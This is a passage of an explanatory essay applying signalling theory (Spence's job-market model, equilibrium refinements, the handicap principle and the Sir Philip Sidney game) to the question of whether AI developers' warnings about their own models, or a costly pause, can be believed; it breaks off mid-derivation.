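# Costly Signaling, Cheap Talk and the Credibility of an AI Development Pause

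## What makes a message informative

Signalling theory is the part of game theory that studies situations in which one person knows something that another wants to know, and gains if the other believes them. *Signalling*, a survey of the field by Kreps and Sobel (1994), gives the standard examples. A worker uses education to show ability to an employer, a low-risk customer accepts a larger deductible to show an insurer their risk is low, and a plaintiff with a strong case holds out for a high settlement. In biology, a strong deer's extra-large antlers show potential mates that it can survive the handicap. A plain statement would not be enough in the human cases, because someone for whom it was false could make the same statement.

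Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) meet this difficulty when they warn about their own products. Suppose a developer announces that its next model is dangerous, and only the developer has seen the test results. An alarmed firm would make this announcement, but a firm that wanted attention might make it too, because calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported such fears at two leading developers, drawing on more than two dozen sources. A day later, *模型太强而不敢发布* (roughly, "Models too powerful to dare release"; 刘, 2026) covered the story for the Chinese outlet Yicai under the question "Warning or marketing?" and noted that some of the public hear such warnings as self-praise.

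A warning about AI can be both sincere and good marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the fear of extinction among AI's builders "is not a marketing stunt", Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that both the risks of AI and the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering can be real. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives the example of the safety document that OpenAI voluntarily published for its model GPT-4, which recounts an alarming episode but leaves out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. Critics in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* suspect that the companies talk about apocalypse to distract people from harm the companies are already doing. Technology leaders answer that they are simply warning people about what is coming.

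Some people have proposed a costly pause as the remedy, since a firm that gives up revenue to stop work presumably means what it says. The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that governments would have to take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions shut down out of fear of its own product. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes a milder step, a three-month halt to capabilities work, with all resources devoted to safety and a way for outsiders to check. Part of the cost would be losing ground to rivals. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American labs and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. Yet the post proposing the three-month pause also suggests that it might not hurt Anthropic's planned share offering, and might even win over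 some investors. If so, the pause would involve little sacrifice. Whether the remedy works depends on who else would pause, which is easier to see first in an example that doesn't involve AI.

### The sender, the receiver and a used car

Kreps and Sobel build their account on a game with two players, a *sender* and a *receiver*. The sender has private information, called the sender's *type*. In their running example, the sender is selling a used car and knows whether it is good (a "peach") or bad (a "lemon"). The buyer has only a *prior belief*, which is the probability the buyer assigns to each type before the seller acts. The seller then sends a *signal*, which can be any message or action the buyer can observe. Here the signal is the length of the warranty, from zero to four months. The buyer sees the warranty, revises the prior into a *posterior belief*, and decides what to pay. Each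 player's outcome may depend on the type, the signal and the buyer's response.

Bayes' rule governs the revision. The posterior probability of a type is the prior probability of that type, times the probability that this type sends the signal, divided by the total probability that anyone sends it. Write this out once for peaches and once for lemons, divide the first by the second, and the total cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

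posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the signal if the car is a peach, divided by its probability if the car is a lemon.

In an invented example, 40 of every 100 cars for sale are peaches and 60 are lemons, so the prior odds on a peach are 2 to 3. Every peach seller offers a warranty, and so does one lemon seller in three, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The posterior odds are then 2 to 1, and a buyer who sees a warranty should believe there is a two-thirds probability that the car is a peach. Counting gives the same answer, since 60 cars carry warranties and 40 of those are peaches.

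A signal is informative only when some types send it more often than others. If every lemon seller also offers a warranty, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the buyer's estimate returns to 40%, however generous the warranty sounds. Even if only one seller in fifty offers a warranty, the buyer learns nothing from it about the car's quality when peach and lemon sellers offer one equally often.

The buyer also learns from the absence of a warranty. In the version where a third of the lemon sellers imitate, a car without a warranty is certainly a lemon. In general, if a signal would raise the receiver's belief, its absence must lower it, because the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the prior. An audience that grows more worried at each corporate warning should therefore grow less worried when an expected warning fails to appear.

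The odds form also shows how much the marketing objection can prove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alarmed firms issue public warnings 90% of the time and unalarmed firms 60% of the time, because warnings sell. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who began at 20% should move up to about 27%. Showing that a firm profits from a warning is a reason to discount it, because the profit suggests that unalarmed firms also warn often, which pushes the ratio towards 1. The warning would be evidence of safety only if unalarmed firms warned *more* often than alarmed ones, which Serazio does not claim.

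### Three patterns of behavior

Nothing so far explains the numbers, such as why a third of the lemon sellers offer a warranty rather than all or none. To explain them, game theorists use the idea of a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, breaks a version of it into three parts: what each type sends, what the receiver believes after each signal, and what the receiver then does. Each type sends the signal that serves it best given how the receiver will respond, and the receiver responds in the way that is best given their beliefs, so nobody has a reason to change course alone. Those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, applied to what the types actually do, wherever the rule applies.

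Suppose that a peach is worth 10,000 dollars to buyers and a lemon 4,000. Buyers compete, so the price equals the car's expected value. Honoring a warranty costs the seller of a peach 500 dollars, because little goes wrong. (This example ignores what the free repairs are worth to the buyer.) Whether the warranty is informative then depends on what it costs the seller of a lemon.

| Equilibrium | Warranty's cost to a lemon seller | Who offers a warranty | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a peach after a warranty | Chance of a peach after no warranty |
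|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | 7,000 | All peach sellers, no lemon sellers | Infinite | 100% | 0% |
| Partially separating | 4,000 | All peach sellers, a third of lemon sellers | 3 | 67% | 0% |
| Pooling | 1,000 | Everyone | 1 | 40% | Bayes' rule gives no answer |

In a *separating equilibrium*, different types of sender send different signals, so the signal reveals the type. If the signal for a good car costs 7,000, a lemon seller who sent it would collect 10,000 and keep 3,000, which is less than the 4,000 they would get by admitting the car is a lemon.

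In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. When the warranty costs a lemon seller only 1,000, everyone offers one, the price settles at the average value of 6,400, and the lemon seller keeps 5,400. Peach sellers have no way to stand out, but they still pay for the warranty because a seller who dropped it would look like the owner of a lemon.

*Partial separation* lies between these, with a signal that shifts the receiver's belief without settling it. It is probably the most useful of the three ideas for thinking about real warnings. At a cost of 4,000, a third of the lemon sellers imitate because a car with a warranty then sells for 8,000, leaving an imitator with 4,000, the same as an honest lemon seller. If fewer imitated, buyers would trust warranties more and the price would rise, making imitation profitable. The price would fall if more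 did, and they would stop.

The last cell of the table shows a weakness in the theory. When every seller offers a warranty, buyers never see a car without one, so they cannot use Bayes' rule to decide what to believe about such a car. The pooling pattern holds because buyers would assume the worst, but nothing in their experience supports that assumption. Beliefs about signals that nobody sends can sustain many different patterns. Even at a cost of 7,000, there is an equilibrium in which no one offers a warranty, because buyers would read nothing into it and sellers would gain nothing by paying for it. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signaling* (2024) describe the same problem in the classic model of education and hiring, which has whole ranges of separating and pooling equilibria. A difference in costs therefore makes an informative signal possible but does not guarantee one,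 because the outcome also depends on what the audience expects.

This matters for an act as unusual as a company closing itself down. A reader commenting on *A frontier AI company should shut down* asked for historical examples of firms that had shut for comparable reasons. The closest anyone offered was the clothing company Patagonia, whose owners gave all of its nonvoting stock, 98% of the company's shares, to a climate nonprofit in 2022, but Patagonia stayed in business. Without a record of who does such things, readers had to guess at the motive. One predicted that many people would think the company was making excuses because it was losing the race.

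### The motive to imitate

When sender and receiver want the same response in every situation, no type of sender gains by posing as another, so ordinary words can be informative without a costly signal. Dean's example is a bomb disposal squad. If one member says that the device is live, the others need no warranty, because misleading them would hurt everyone, including the speaker.

In the used-car market, by contrast, both kinds of seller want the high price. A lemon seller whom buyers mistake for a peach seller collects an extra 6,000 dollars. The motive to imitate is this gain to one type from getting the response the receiver would give to another. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) builds the same motive into a model where types run along a scale and the sender always wants the receiver to think the type is higher than it is. Not every type has to be in conflict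 with the receiver. The owner of a peach and the buyer both want the truth to come out, but imitation by owners of lemons prevents it. Under pooling, the honest seller of a peach gets 6,400 dollars instead of 10,000, and the difference goes to the owners of lemons.

Whether an AI developer gains more by feigning alarm or calm depends on the audience. Investors who want powerful models may reward a firm for sounding frightened of its own model. Customers who want a dependable office assistant, or a regulator able to forbid a release, may reward a firm for sounding calm, which gives an alarmed firm a motive to imitate an unworried one. Critics who call warnings advertising are thinking of investors, and they may well be right about them. But a public warning reaches all of these audiences at once, and it isn't obvious whether the overall incentive is to sound alarmed or calm.

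### Ways to be believed

A credible message needs something that keeps the wrong senders from imitating it. A cost that differs by type can do this. A warranty, for example, costs the seller of a good car (a "peach") little and the seller of a bad one (a "lemon") a great deal. More generally, the *single-crossing condition* requires that a stronger signal be relatively more worthwhile for one type than for the other. If a lemon seller would accept a longer warranty in return for some higher price, then a peach seller must strictly prefer that trade. Kreps and Sobel show that under this condition a higher type never sends a weaker signal than a lower type does, though types may still pool by sending the same signal. They also warn that the condition fails in some settings and is not natural in models of lawsuits. The warranty satisfies it because bad cars break down. It is much less clear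 that the revenue an AI developer loses by pausing does, since the money may be worth the same to an alarmed firm as to an unalarmed one.

The bomb squad's messages are informative because it shares an interest with its listeners, but partial common interest can also be enough. Dean sets out models in which people whose interests only partly agree still convey some information through costless messages, though there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message.

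A sender can also make a sacrifice that costs every type of sender the same amount, which economists call burned money. This can still separate honest senders from the rest if the types differ in how much they gain from the receiver's response. A binding promise works differently. It costs little to make but a lot to break, so it deters mainly those who expect to break it. Writers on AI policy often call both "costly signals". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defined the term in a 2023 brief as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price on backing down. The brief counts sunk costs as costly signals, but its definition fits them less well than it fits promises, because a firm that has already forgone revenue has lost it whether or not it backs down.

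The remaining protections limit lying itself. Kartik describes a range from cheap talk to evidence that the sender can withhold but not falsify. Most communication falls in between, where people can misreport but risk an audit, have to work to falsify records, or simply dislike lying. The stronger these deterrents, the less the sender exaggerates. A mechanic's report that the seller cannot forge is an example of evidence. The seller can still withhold it, but a buyer who knows that sellers can get such a report will wonder why this seller hasn't shown one.

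## Signals that cost dishonest senders more: Spence's model

The standard model of a signal that costs dishonest senders more comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about hiring. An employer cannot tell how productive an applicant is before hiring them, and perhaps not for some time afterwards. Any applicant can claim to be productive, but applicants also have a record of schooling, and Spence showed that this record can be informative even if school taught them nothing useful. Spence shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for this work. According to the prize's background paper, *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001), a fundamental insight of the model is that signaling succeeds only if its cost differs enough between senders.

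Spence modeled the job market as a loop. The employer sets wages based on beliefs about how schooling relates to productivity, and applicants look at those wages to decide how much schooling to get. After hiring them, the employer learns how productive they are and revises the beliefs before the next applicants arrive. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the employer's experience never contradicts.

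### The worked example

Workers are either low types, who produce 1 unit of value for the employer, or high types, who produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs a low type *y* and a high type *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money. Education doesn't change what either type produces.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least some threshold amount of education, *y\**, is a high type, and that everyone else is a low type. The employer pays workers what they expect them to produce, so the wage is 2 at or above the threshold and 1 below it. No worker will choose any amount except 0 or *y\**, because anything in between costs something without raising the wage, and so does anything beyond *y\**. The employer's beliefs are then correct if low types stay at 0 and high types go to *y\**:

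low types stay at 0 if 1 ≥ 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** ≥ 1

high types choose *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 ≥ 1, which means *y\** ≤ 2

Any threshold from 1 to 2 therefore separates the types, although at exactly 1 or 2 one type is indifferent and must choose as the employer expects. The table shows what happens inside and outside this range. A worker of either type who skips education earns 1.

| Threshold *y\** | Low type's wage minus cost, if educated | High type's wage minus cost, if educated | Who gets educated | Are the employer's beliefs right? |
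|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Both types | No, some educated workers are low types |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | High types | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | High types | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | High types | Yes |
| 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Nobody | No, some uneducated workers are high types |

A threshold of 2 tells the employer nothing that a threshold of 1 would not. It only costs high types another half unit.

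### When both types would be better off without the signal

If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average. Write *q* for the share of low types:

pooling wage = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 2 = 2 − *q*

Low types always prefer pooling to separation, since the pooling wage of 2 − *q* is more than the 1 they get under separation. High types get 2 − *y\**/2 under separation, which beats the pooling wage only if *y\** is less than 2*q*. The threshold *y\** has to be at least 1, so high types can gain from signaling only if *q* is above one half, that is, if they are a minority.

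When 80% of workers are low types, the pooling wage is 1.2, and high types do better by paying for education and keeping 1.5. When only 20% are low types, everyone could receive a pooling wage of 1.8. The lowest education threshold that separates the types leaves low types with 1 and high types with 1.5, so both are worse off than if all workers received the pooling wage.

With an even split of high and low types, 100 workers produce 150 units whether or not anyone studies, but under separation the 50 high types spend at least 25 units in total on education that produces nothing. A high type who refused to study would do even worse, because the employer would assume they were a low type and pay them 1, so only a group acting together could end this spending.

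Spence added that a real employer may gain from knowing workers' abilities, since it helps to put the right people in the right jobs. The example leaves out this benefit and anything students learn. *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (Spence, 2002), the published Nobel lecture, added learning to the analysis. When education also raises productivity, some of the spending on it would be worthwhile even if employers could see ability directly. But Spence had already noted in the 1973 paper that if education is productive enough, everyone may get a lot of it, and then it no longer distinguishes anyone.

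### The single-crossing condition

The assumption that makes separation possible has a general form. Let *u*(*t*, *s*, *a*) be the payoff to a sender of type *t* who sends signal *s* and gets response *a*. Take a low type L and a high type H, a weaker signal *s*₁ that gets response *a*₁, and a stronger signal *s*₂ that gets response *a*₂. In the version that Kreps and Sobel give, the single-crossing condition is:

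if *u*(L, *s*₂, *a*₂) ≥ *u*(L, *s*₁, *a*₁), then *u*(H, *s*₂, *a*₂) > *u*(H, *s*₁, *a*₁)

In the warranty example, the single-crossing condition means that a peach seller strictly gains from any exchange of more coverage for a higher price that a lemon seller would accept. In Spence's example, a low type will get one more unit of education for a raise of 1, while a high type will do so for any raise above 0.5. The name comes from a graph of wages against education. A line joining combinations that a low type likes equally well has a slope of 1, and the equivalent line for a high type has a slope of 1/2, so the two can cross only once.

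If education instead costs both types *y*, low types stay out only if the threshold *y\** is at least 1, and high types take part only if it is at most 1. At exactly 1, everybody is indifferent, so high types have no more reason to study than low types do. Making education ten times as expensive for everyone only moves this threshold to 0.1. Spence concluded that education could never convey useful information in such a market.

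In this model, the least a high type can spend to stand out depends on the ratio of the two types' costs, not on their overall level. If education costs low types 10*y* and high types 5*y*, the separating thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.2, and the least a high type can spend is 0.5, as before. More generally, if the costs per unit are *c* for low types and *d* for high types, the lowest separating threshold is 1/*c*, and a high type spends *d*/*c* to reach it. As the two costs approach each other, a high type has to spend nearly the whole wage gain of 1, so honest senders gain almost nothing from the signal even before it stops working. The size of a sacrifice is therefore not enough to prove sincerity.

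A difference in cost is also not enough if the signal comes only in large increments. In Spence's illustration, workers can buy either one unit of education or three. Three units cost a high type 1.5, more than the wage gain, and one unit is cheap enough for low types to copy. Shutting down a company is also a signal that comes only in a large increment.

### Equal costs and unequal benefits

Senders can also differ in what they gain from being believed. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* states the requirement in terms of net benefit, which must vary across types of sender. Advertising is the classic case. A television campaign costs the same whether the product is good or bad, and many campaigns give almost no information about quality. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) and *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom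 and Roberts, 1986) explained how the spending itself could still be informative.

Their explanation relies on repeat purchases. In an invented example, buyers cannot judge a new product until they have tried it, and they buy only if they expect it to be good. If they do buy, the firm earns 2 million dollars from first purchases, whether the product is good or bad. Customers buy again only if the product is good, which earns the firm another 4 million. A campaign costing 3 million would leave the good firm 3 million ahead and the bad firm 1 million behind, so only the good firm advertises, and buyers can correctly infer that an advertised product is good. Any campaign costing between 2 and 6 million would have the same effect, but below 2 million the bad firm would advertise too.

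The single-crossing condition holds here because a good firm would pay more than a bad one for the same favorable response. It would fail in a market where the bad product was so cheap to make that its maker earned 5 million from first purchases alone, while the good firm earned 4 million from first and repeat purchases together. The bad firm could then profitably copy any campaign the good firm could afford.

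### Choosing among many equilibria

Spence's example has infinitely many separating equilibria, one for each education threshold from 1 to 2, and the threshold can differ between groups for arbitrary reasons. Spence imagined men and women with the same abilities and education costs, and an employer who expects 1.1 units of education from able men and 1.9 from able women. After education costs, able men keep 1.45 and able women keep 1.05. The employer isn't prejudiced in the ordinary sense, and experience confirms all of the employer's beliefs.

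Pooling is also possible, for the same reason as in the used-car market. If employers pay the average wage of 2 − *q* to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else, all workers acquire *y\** units if *y\** is at most 1 − *q*. With an even split between the two types of worker, employers could require up to half a unit of education from everyone and learn nothing from it about any of them.

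Economists usually single out the *Riley outcome*, the separating equilibrium with the least waste. Each type sends the weakest signal that the type below would not want to copy. In Spence's example, low types get no education and keep 1, while high types get 1 unit and keep 1.5. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, constructs the outcome one type at a time. If a third type produced 3 and paid *y*/3 for education, the three types would get 0, 1 and 3 units of education.

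Riley (1979), in *Informational Equilibrium*, studied whether such outcomes could last in a competitive market. Suppose only 20% of workers are low types. An employer could offer everyone a wage of 1.7 with no education required. All workers would accept, since low types keep only 1 and high types 1.5 in the separating equilibrium. The employer would make 0.1 per worker, and the separating equilibrium would break down. As Kreps and Sobel describe it, Riley's answer was that rivals can react with new offers. A rival could offer 1.95 to workers with 0.4 units of education. High types would switch because they would keep 1.75, but low types would keep only 1.55 and stay with the first employer. That employer would then be paying 1.7 to workers who produce 1, so an employer who foresees this won't make the original offer.

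Cho and Kreps (1987) took a different route, by restricting what the receiver may believe about a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium. Game theorists call such a restriction a *refinement*, and theirs is the *intuitive criterion*. It has two steps:

1. Rule out every type that would do worse by sending the unexpected signal than by sticking to the equilibrium, even if the receiver responded in the best way that any belief could justify.
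2. If some remaining type would certainly do better by sending it, once the receiver believes that only the remaining types would, reject the equilibrium.

In the separating equilibrium with a threshold of 1.5, high types keep 1.25. Suppose a worker gets only 1.1 units of education. A low type could keep at most 0.9 this way, less than the 1 they already have, so the employer should conclude that the worker is a high type and pay 2. The high type then keeps 1.45, which is more than 1.25, so the equilibrium fails. The same argument rules out every threshold above 1.

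The intuitive criterion also rules out pooling. Suppose half the workers are low types, half are high types, and none get any education, so everyone earns 1.5. A low type who got 0.6 units of education would net at most 1.4, while a high type could net 1.7. Only a high type could gain from this, so the employer should believe that a worker with 0.6 units is a high type. High types would then get the education and leave the pool, so only the Riley outcome remains.

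The intuitive criterion is less decisive outside this simple case. Wolitzky shows that with three or more types it no longer picks out a single equilibrium, so economists turn to a stricter rule called D1. Under D1, the receiver rules out a type if some other type would strictly gain from sending the unexpected signal under every response that would tempt the first type to send it. *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market* (Noldeke and Van Damme, 1990) shows that the intuitive criterion is also less effective when the signal has an upper limit. Suppose nobody can get more than 0.8 units of education and the types are evenly split. Everyone might then get 0.4 units, with low types keeping 1.1 and high types 1.3. A worker would need more than 0.9 units to rule out being a low type, which is above the limit.

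### What critics doubt

Cho and Kreps admitted that their criterion "is not completely intuitive". The best-known objection came from Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 prize with Spence. If only 1% of workers are low types and no one signals, everyone earns 1.99. A worker who gets 0.016 units of education could keep at most 1.984 as a low type but 1.992 as a high type, so under the intuitive criterion the employer should take this tiny amount as proof of ability, and pooling breaks down. The equilibrium that replaces it leaves low types with 1 and high types with 1.5, so separating out the 1% makes everyone much worse off.

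Stiglitz pointed out that if all high types got 0.016 units, employers would learn that workers without education were low types and would pay them 1. Low types would then want to copy the high types, since that would leave them with 1.984. The argument ruled out low types only by assuming that they could still earn 1.99. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, traces the problem to the criterion's two steps, which switch from the belief most favorable to the sender to the least favorable one.

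Kreps and Sobel consider a related feature perhaps the least appealing of all. In their used-car market, owners of good cars have to offer the same long warranties whether bad cars make up half the market or 1% of it, but they would need no warranty if there were no bad cars.

Critics have proposed comparing whole equilibria instead. *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) introduced the *undefeated equilibrium*, in which the receiver, where possible, reads an unexpected signal as an attempt to move to another equilibrium that its senders prefer. In standard models like Spence's, Zeng's alternative picks the equilibrium that is best for the highest type. In the worked example, that means no signaling when low types are a minority and the Riley outcome when they are a majority. This seems more believable than predicting costly signaling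 whenever *q* is above zero.

One defense of the Riley outcome avoids Stiglitz's objection. Wolitzky describes models in which many senders and receivers learn from experience. People try every signal at some point, and receivers learn what each one means from what happened when it was sent. In games like Spence's, where all types value a raise equally, these models lead to the Riley outcome, as D1 does. But the defense requires a large population with a lot of practice, which an audience watching something for the first time doesn't have.

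Weiss (1983) and Admati and Perry (1987) raised another objection, about timing. If only high types enroll in school, enrolling already proves ability. Employers would offer them a wage of 2 on the first day, before they had done most of the schooling, and low types would then enroll as well. The problem could affect any signal whose cost builds up over time, including a halt to a company's research.

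Noldeke and Van Damme tested the argument in a model where employers can make offers throughout a worker's education. Under a demanding refinement, complete separation is indeed impossible when there is a fixed gap between offers. But as the gap shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the Riley outcome, provided that education can last long enough. Turning down early offers commits the worker to staying in school for a while, so the cost is real. This weakens the objection, although the result depends on the refinement.

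### Evidence from the laboratory

Experiments can distinguish signaling from learning in school because the experimenter decides who is productive and sells an "education" that doesn't raise productivity. Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008), in *Job-market signaling and screening*, had participants play workers and employers in a version of Spence's game. The more productive workers bought education more often, and employers bid more for workers who had bought it. The tendency was strong, but the separation between more and less productive workers was not complete, as it is in the model.

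*Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (Cooper, Garvin and Kagel 1997) reports an experiment with an established firm that knows its own costs and a rival deciding whether to enter the market. A low-cost firm can produce more than it otherwise would to show the rival that entering would be a mistake. At first, participants playing established firms mostly chose the output that would have been best if no one were watching, and play was not in any equilibrium. High-cost firms then began to copy low-cost ones, and where copying could not last, low-cost firms learned to raise output beyond what high-cost firms would match. This looks much more like Spence's loop of experience than like the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion.

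Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, tested the refinements using decisions involving a firm and a less informed outside investor. The intuitive criterion predicted people's choices poorly, and the undefeated refinement did better. So laboratory experiments support Spence's basic mechanism, but give less support to the intuitive criterion, the most popular way of choosing among the model's equilibria.

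### Evidence from schools and jobs

Outside the laboratory, the rival explanation is the *human capital* theory, that education makes people more productive. A lot of money depends on which explanation is right. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes put American spending on education at 4.8% of gross domestic product in 2013, not counting the time students could have spent working. Both theories predict that educated people earn more, so a useful test has to look at something else, where their predictions differ.

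The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' review discusses two studies of how schooling choices affect other people. Lang and Kropp (1986) examined laws that raise the minimum school-leaving age. If people stay in school to stand out, a law that keeps the least able there longer should lead others to stay longer too, even if it doesn't directly affect them. Bedard (2001) examined access to universities. When more of the ablest high school graduates can go on to university, those who stop after high school look less impressive as a group, which gives weaker students less reason to finish. Enrollment and dropout data fitted these signaling predictions but not a pure human capital model, though the results are consistent with schools also teaching useful things.

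Other tests follow wages over a career. Riley reasoned that schooling should matter most to employers where productivity is hard to measure, and that pay should track schooling less closely as employers learn about their workers. The data supported this. Farber and Gibbons (1996) predicted instead that the wage gain from education would stay constant, while abilities that employers could not see at first would affect wages more over time. Data on young Americans supported this too. The findings are compatible, since pay can vary more for other reasons while the gain from education stays the same. However, they are mainly evidence that employers learn about ability, and weaker evidence on whether education had increased it.

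An employer's actions can also carry information. Gibbons and Katz (1991) compared workers who were similar on paper but had lost their jobs in different ways. When a firm chooses whom to dismiss, other employers may suspect that it dismissed its weakest workers, but they can't infer this from a plant closure. Workers who lost their jobs in closures found new ones more easily and at higher wages. The evidence from insurance is more mixed. Puetz and Snow (1994) found signs of signaling in one car insurer's data, while Chiappori and Salanié (2000) found no statistically significant evidence that higher-risk drivers chose better coverage.

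The cleanest field test concerns the GED, an exam that Americans who left high school early can pass to earn a substitute for a diploma. States used to set different passing marks, so a score that earned the certificate in one state could fall short in another. *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED* (Tyler, Murnane and Willett, 2000) used these differences to compare people's later earnings. It found that the certificate raised earnings by 10 to 19% for young white dropouts near the passing mark, but had no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts.

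Because the comparison holds test scores fixed, differences in measured skill can't easily explain the gain. Some of it could still come from training, since the certificate also gives access to college. The study covers only half of Spence's mechanism, because it measures what a certificate is worth to its holder but not whether getting one is more costly for less productive people.

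## Animal signals and the handicap principle

Biologists, unlike economists, came to costly signals through animals whose ornaments seem to make survival harder. A peacock's train attracts peahens, but it also looks like a burden. A weak male would also gain from extra matings, so it isn't obvious why a peahen should take a large train as evidence of strength. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that the burden itself is the evidence. Such ornaments are *handicaps*, useful to the choosing sex because they test a mate's quality.

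This idea became the *handicap principle*, for decades the leading explanation of honest signals in animals. Biologists call a signal *honest* when it reliably tracks the sender's quality. An animal can signal honestly without intending to or understanding the signal, as long as natural selection can shape the link between its condition and its display.

### Zahavi's test and its critics

Many biologists would accept that honest signals are often costly, but Zahavi made the stronger claim that waste is what makes them honest. In a later book, quoted in Penn and Számadó's long critical history of the idea, *The Handicap Principle* (2019), Amotz and Avishag Zahavi argue that wasting something proves "that one has enough assets to waste and more". Zahavi even proposed that signals evolve under a special "signal selection", which favors waste where ordinary natural selection favors efficiency.

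In the 1975 version of the handicap principle, a handicap works as a test of survival. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak males grow long tails, and another 100 of each do not. Among the short-tailed males, 80% of the strong and 40% of the weak survive to breed. Among the long-tailed males, the figures are 60% and 10%. Strong males therefore make up 86% of the long-tailed survivors (60 of 70), compared with 67% of the short-tailed survivors (80 of 120), so a female who picks a long-tailed male is more likely to get a strong mate.

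But her sons inherit the tail too. If sons are copies of their fathers, 53% of a long-tailed male's sons survive, against 67% of a short-tailed male's. If daughters inherit the strength without the tail, survival among all the long-tailed male's offspring averages 64%, still below the short-tailed male's 67%. John Maynard Smith raised this objection in 1976, and several mathematical models of the period confirmed it. Long tails could still spread if most females already preferred them, because long-tailed sons would then find more mates. But that is Ronald Fisher's older theory of runaway selection, in which a tail need not indicate anything about its owner.

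Richard Dawkins objected that if selection favored handicaps because they are handicaps, it should favor males with one leg and one eye. Costly traits can evolve, but only because they bring a benefit that outweighs the cost.

Zahavi published a different version in 1977, which has held up much better. In it, each male adjusts the size of his ornament to his condition, and an ornament of a given size costs a strong male less than a weak one. Penn and Számadó treat it as a separate hypothesis because it requires neither waste nor a special kind of selection.

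### What Grafen assumed

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, turned the argument into a game. A male's true quality is *q*, which females cannot see. He displays a signal of size *s*, and females infer from it a perceived quality *p*. His fitness, or expected reproductive success, depends on all three and is written *w*(*s*, *p*, *q*). Write *w*ₛ for the change in fitness from a slightly larger signal, and *w*ₚ for the change from seeming slightly better to females. Apart from technical conditions, Grafen assumed:

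- *w*ₛ < 0, so signaling is costly
- *w*ₚ > 0, so males gain from seeming better
- *w*ₛ / *w*ₚ strictly increases with *q*

The last assumption is easier to understand with its sign reversed. −*w*ₛ / *w*ₚ is the improvement in perceived quality that a male needs to make up for the fitness he loses by signaling slightly more, and it must be smaller for better males. This is the single-crossing condition from Spence's model, with perceived quality in place of the wage. Grafen thought the economic models offered biologists little insight, since a seller receives the buyer's payment but no one receives the resources a peacock uses to signal. Penn and Számadó call Grafen's and Spence's models nearly identical, and they are right about the condition that separates the types.

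Grafen proved that under these assumptions there is an *evolutionarily stable* pair of strategies, the biological counterpart of an equilibrium, in which better males display larger signals and females correctly infer each male's quality. Conversely, Grafen argued that wherever such a pattern is stable, signals must be honest and costly, and increasing a signal must cost worse males more.

In Grafen's own example, *q* is a male's chance of survival at the smallest possible signal, which has size 1. With a signal of size *s*, his chance is *q* to the power *s*. Going from size 1 to size 2 reduces the survival chances of a male with *q* = 0.8 by a fifth, and those of a male with *q* = 0.2 by four fifths. The table is for a case in which matings rise with the cube of perceived quality and the worst male has a *q* of 0.2.

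| Survival at the smallest signal | Size of signal at equilibrium | Survival with that signal | Matings if he survives, compared with the worst male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 40% | 2.7 | 8.5% | 8 |
| 80% | 6.9 | 21% | 64 |

The best male's ornament removes most of his chance of survival, but the extra matings more than make up for it. A male of middling quality with the same ornament would survive only about 0.2% of the time, and even 64 times the matings would not make up for that. The best male still survives slightly more often than the worst, despite his much larger ornament. Grafen therefore warned against testing the theory by looking for a negative correlation between ornaments and survival.

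Grafen concluded that signaling between parties with conflicting interests must involve waste, "as only costs enforce honesty". Most of the field agreed. Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi, and Dawkins revised his criticism of Zahavi's idea in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*.

### Begging chicks and the Sir Philip Sidney game

Maynard Smith then devised a simpler model in 1991, the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after an Elizabethan poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. The game became one of the standard illustrations of the handicap principle, and *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* treats it as the principle's best case.

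In one version, a parent has some food and a chick that is either needy or healthy, and only the chick knows which. Giving up the food lowers the parent's chance of survival by *d*. Getting it raises a needy chick's chance by *a* and a healthy chick's by a smaller amount, *b*. The chick can beg or stay silent, and begging lowers its own chance by *c*. Because the two share genes, each one's payoff is its own chance of survival plus *k* times the other's, where *k* is their relatedness.

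Suppose the parent feeds a chick that begs and ignores one that doesn't. A needy chick that begs gets 1 − *c* + *k*(1 − *d*), and if it stays silent it gets 1 − *a* + *k*. The comparison for a healthy chick is the same with *b* in place of *a*. Begging is honest when both of these hold:

needy chicks beg if *a* ≥ *c* + *kd*

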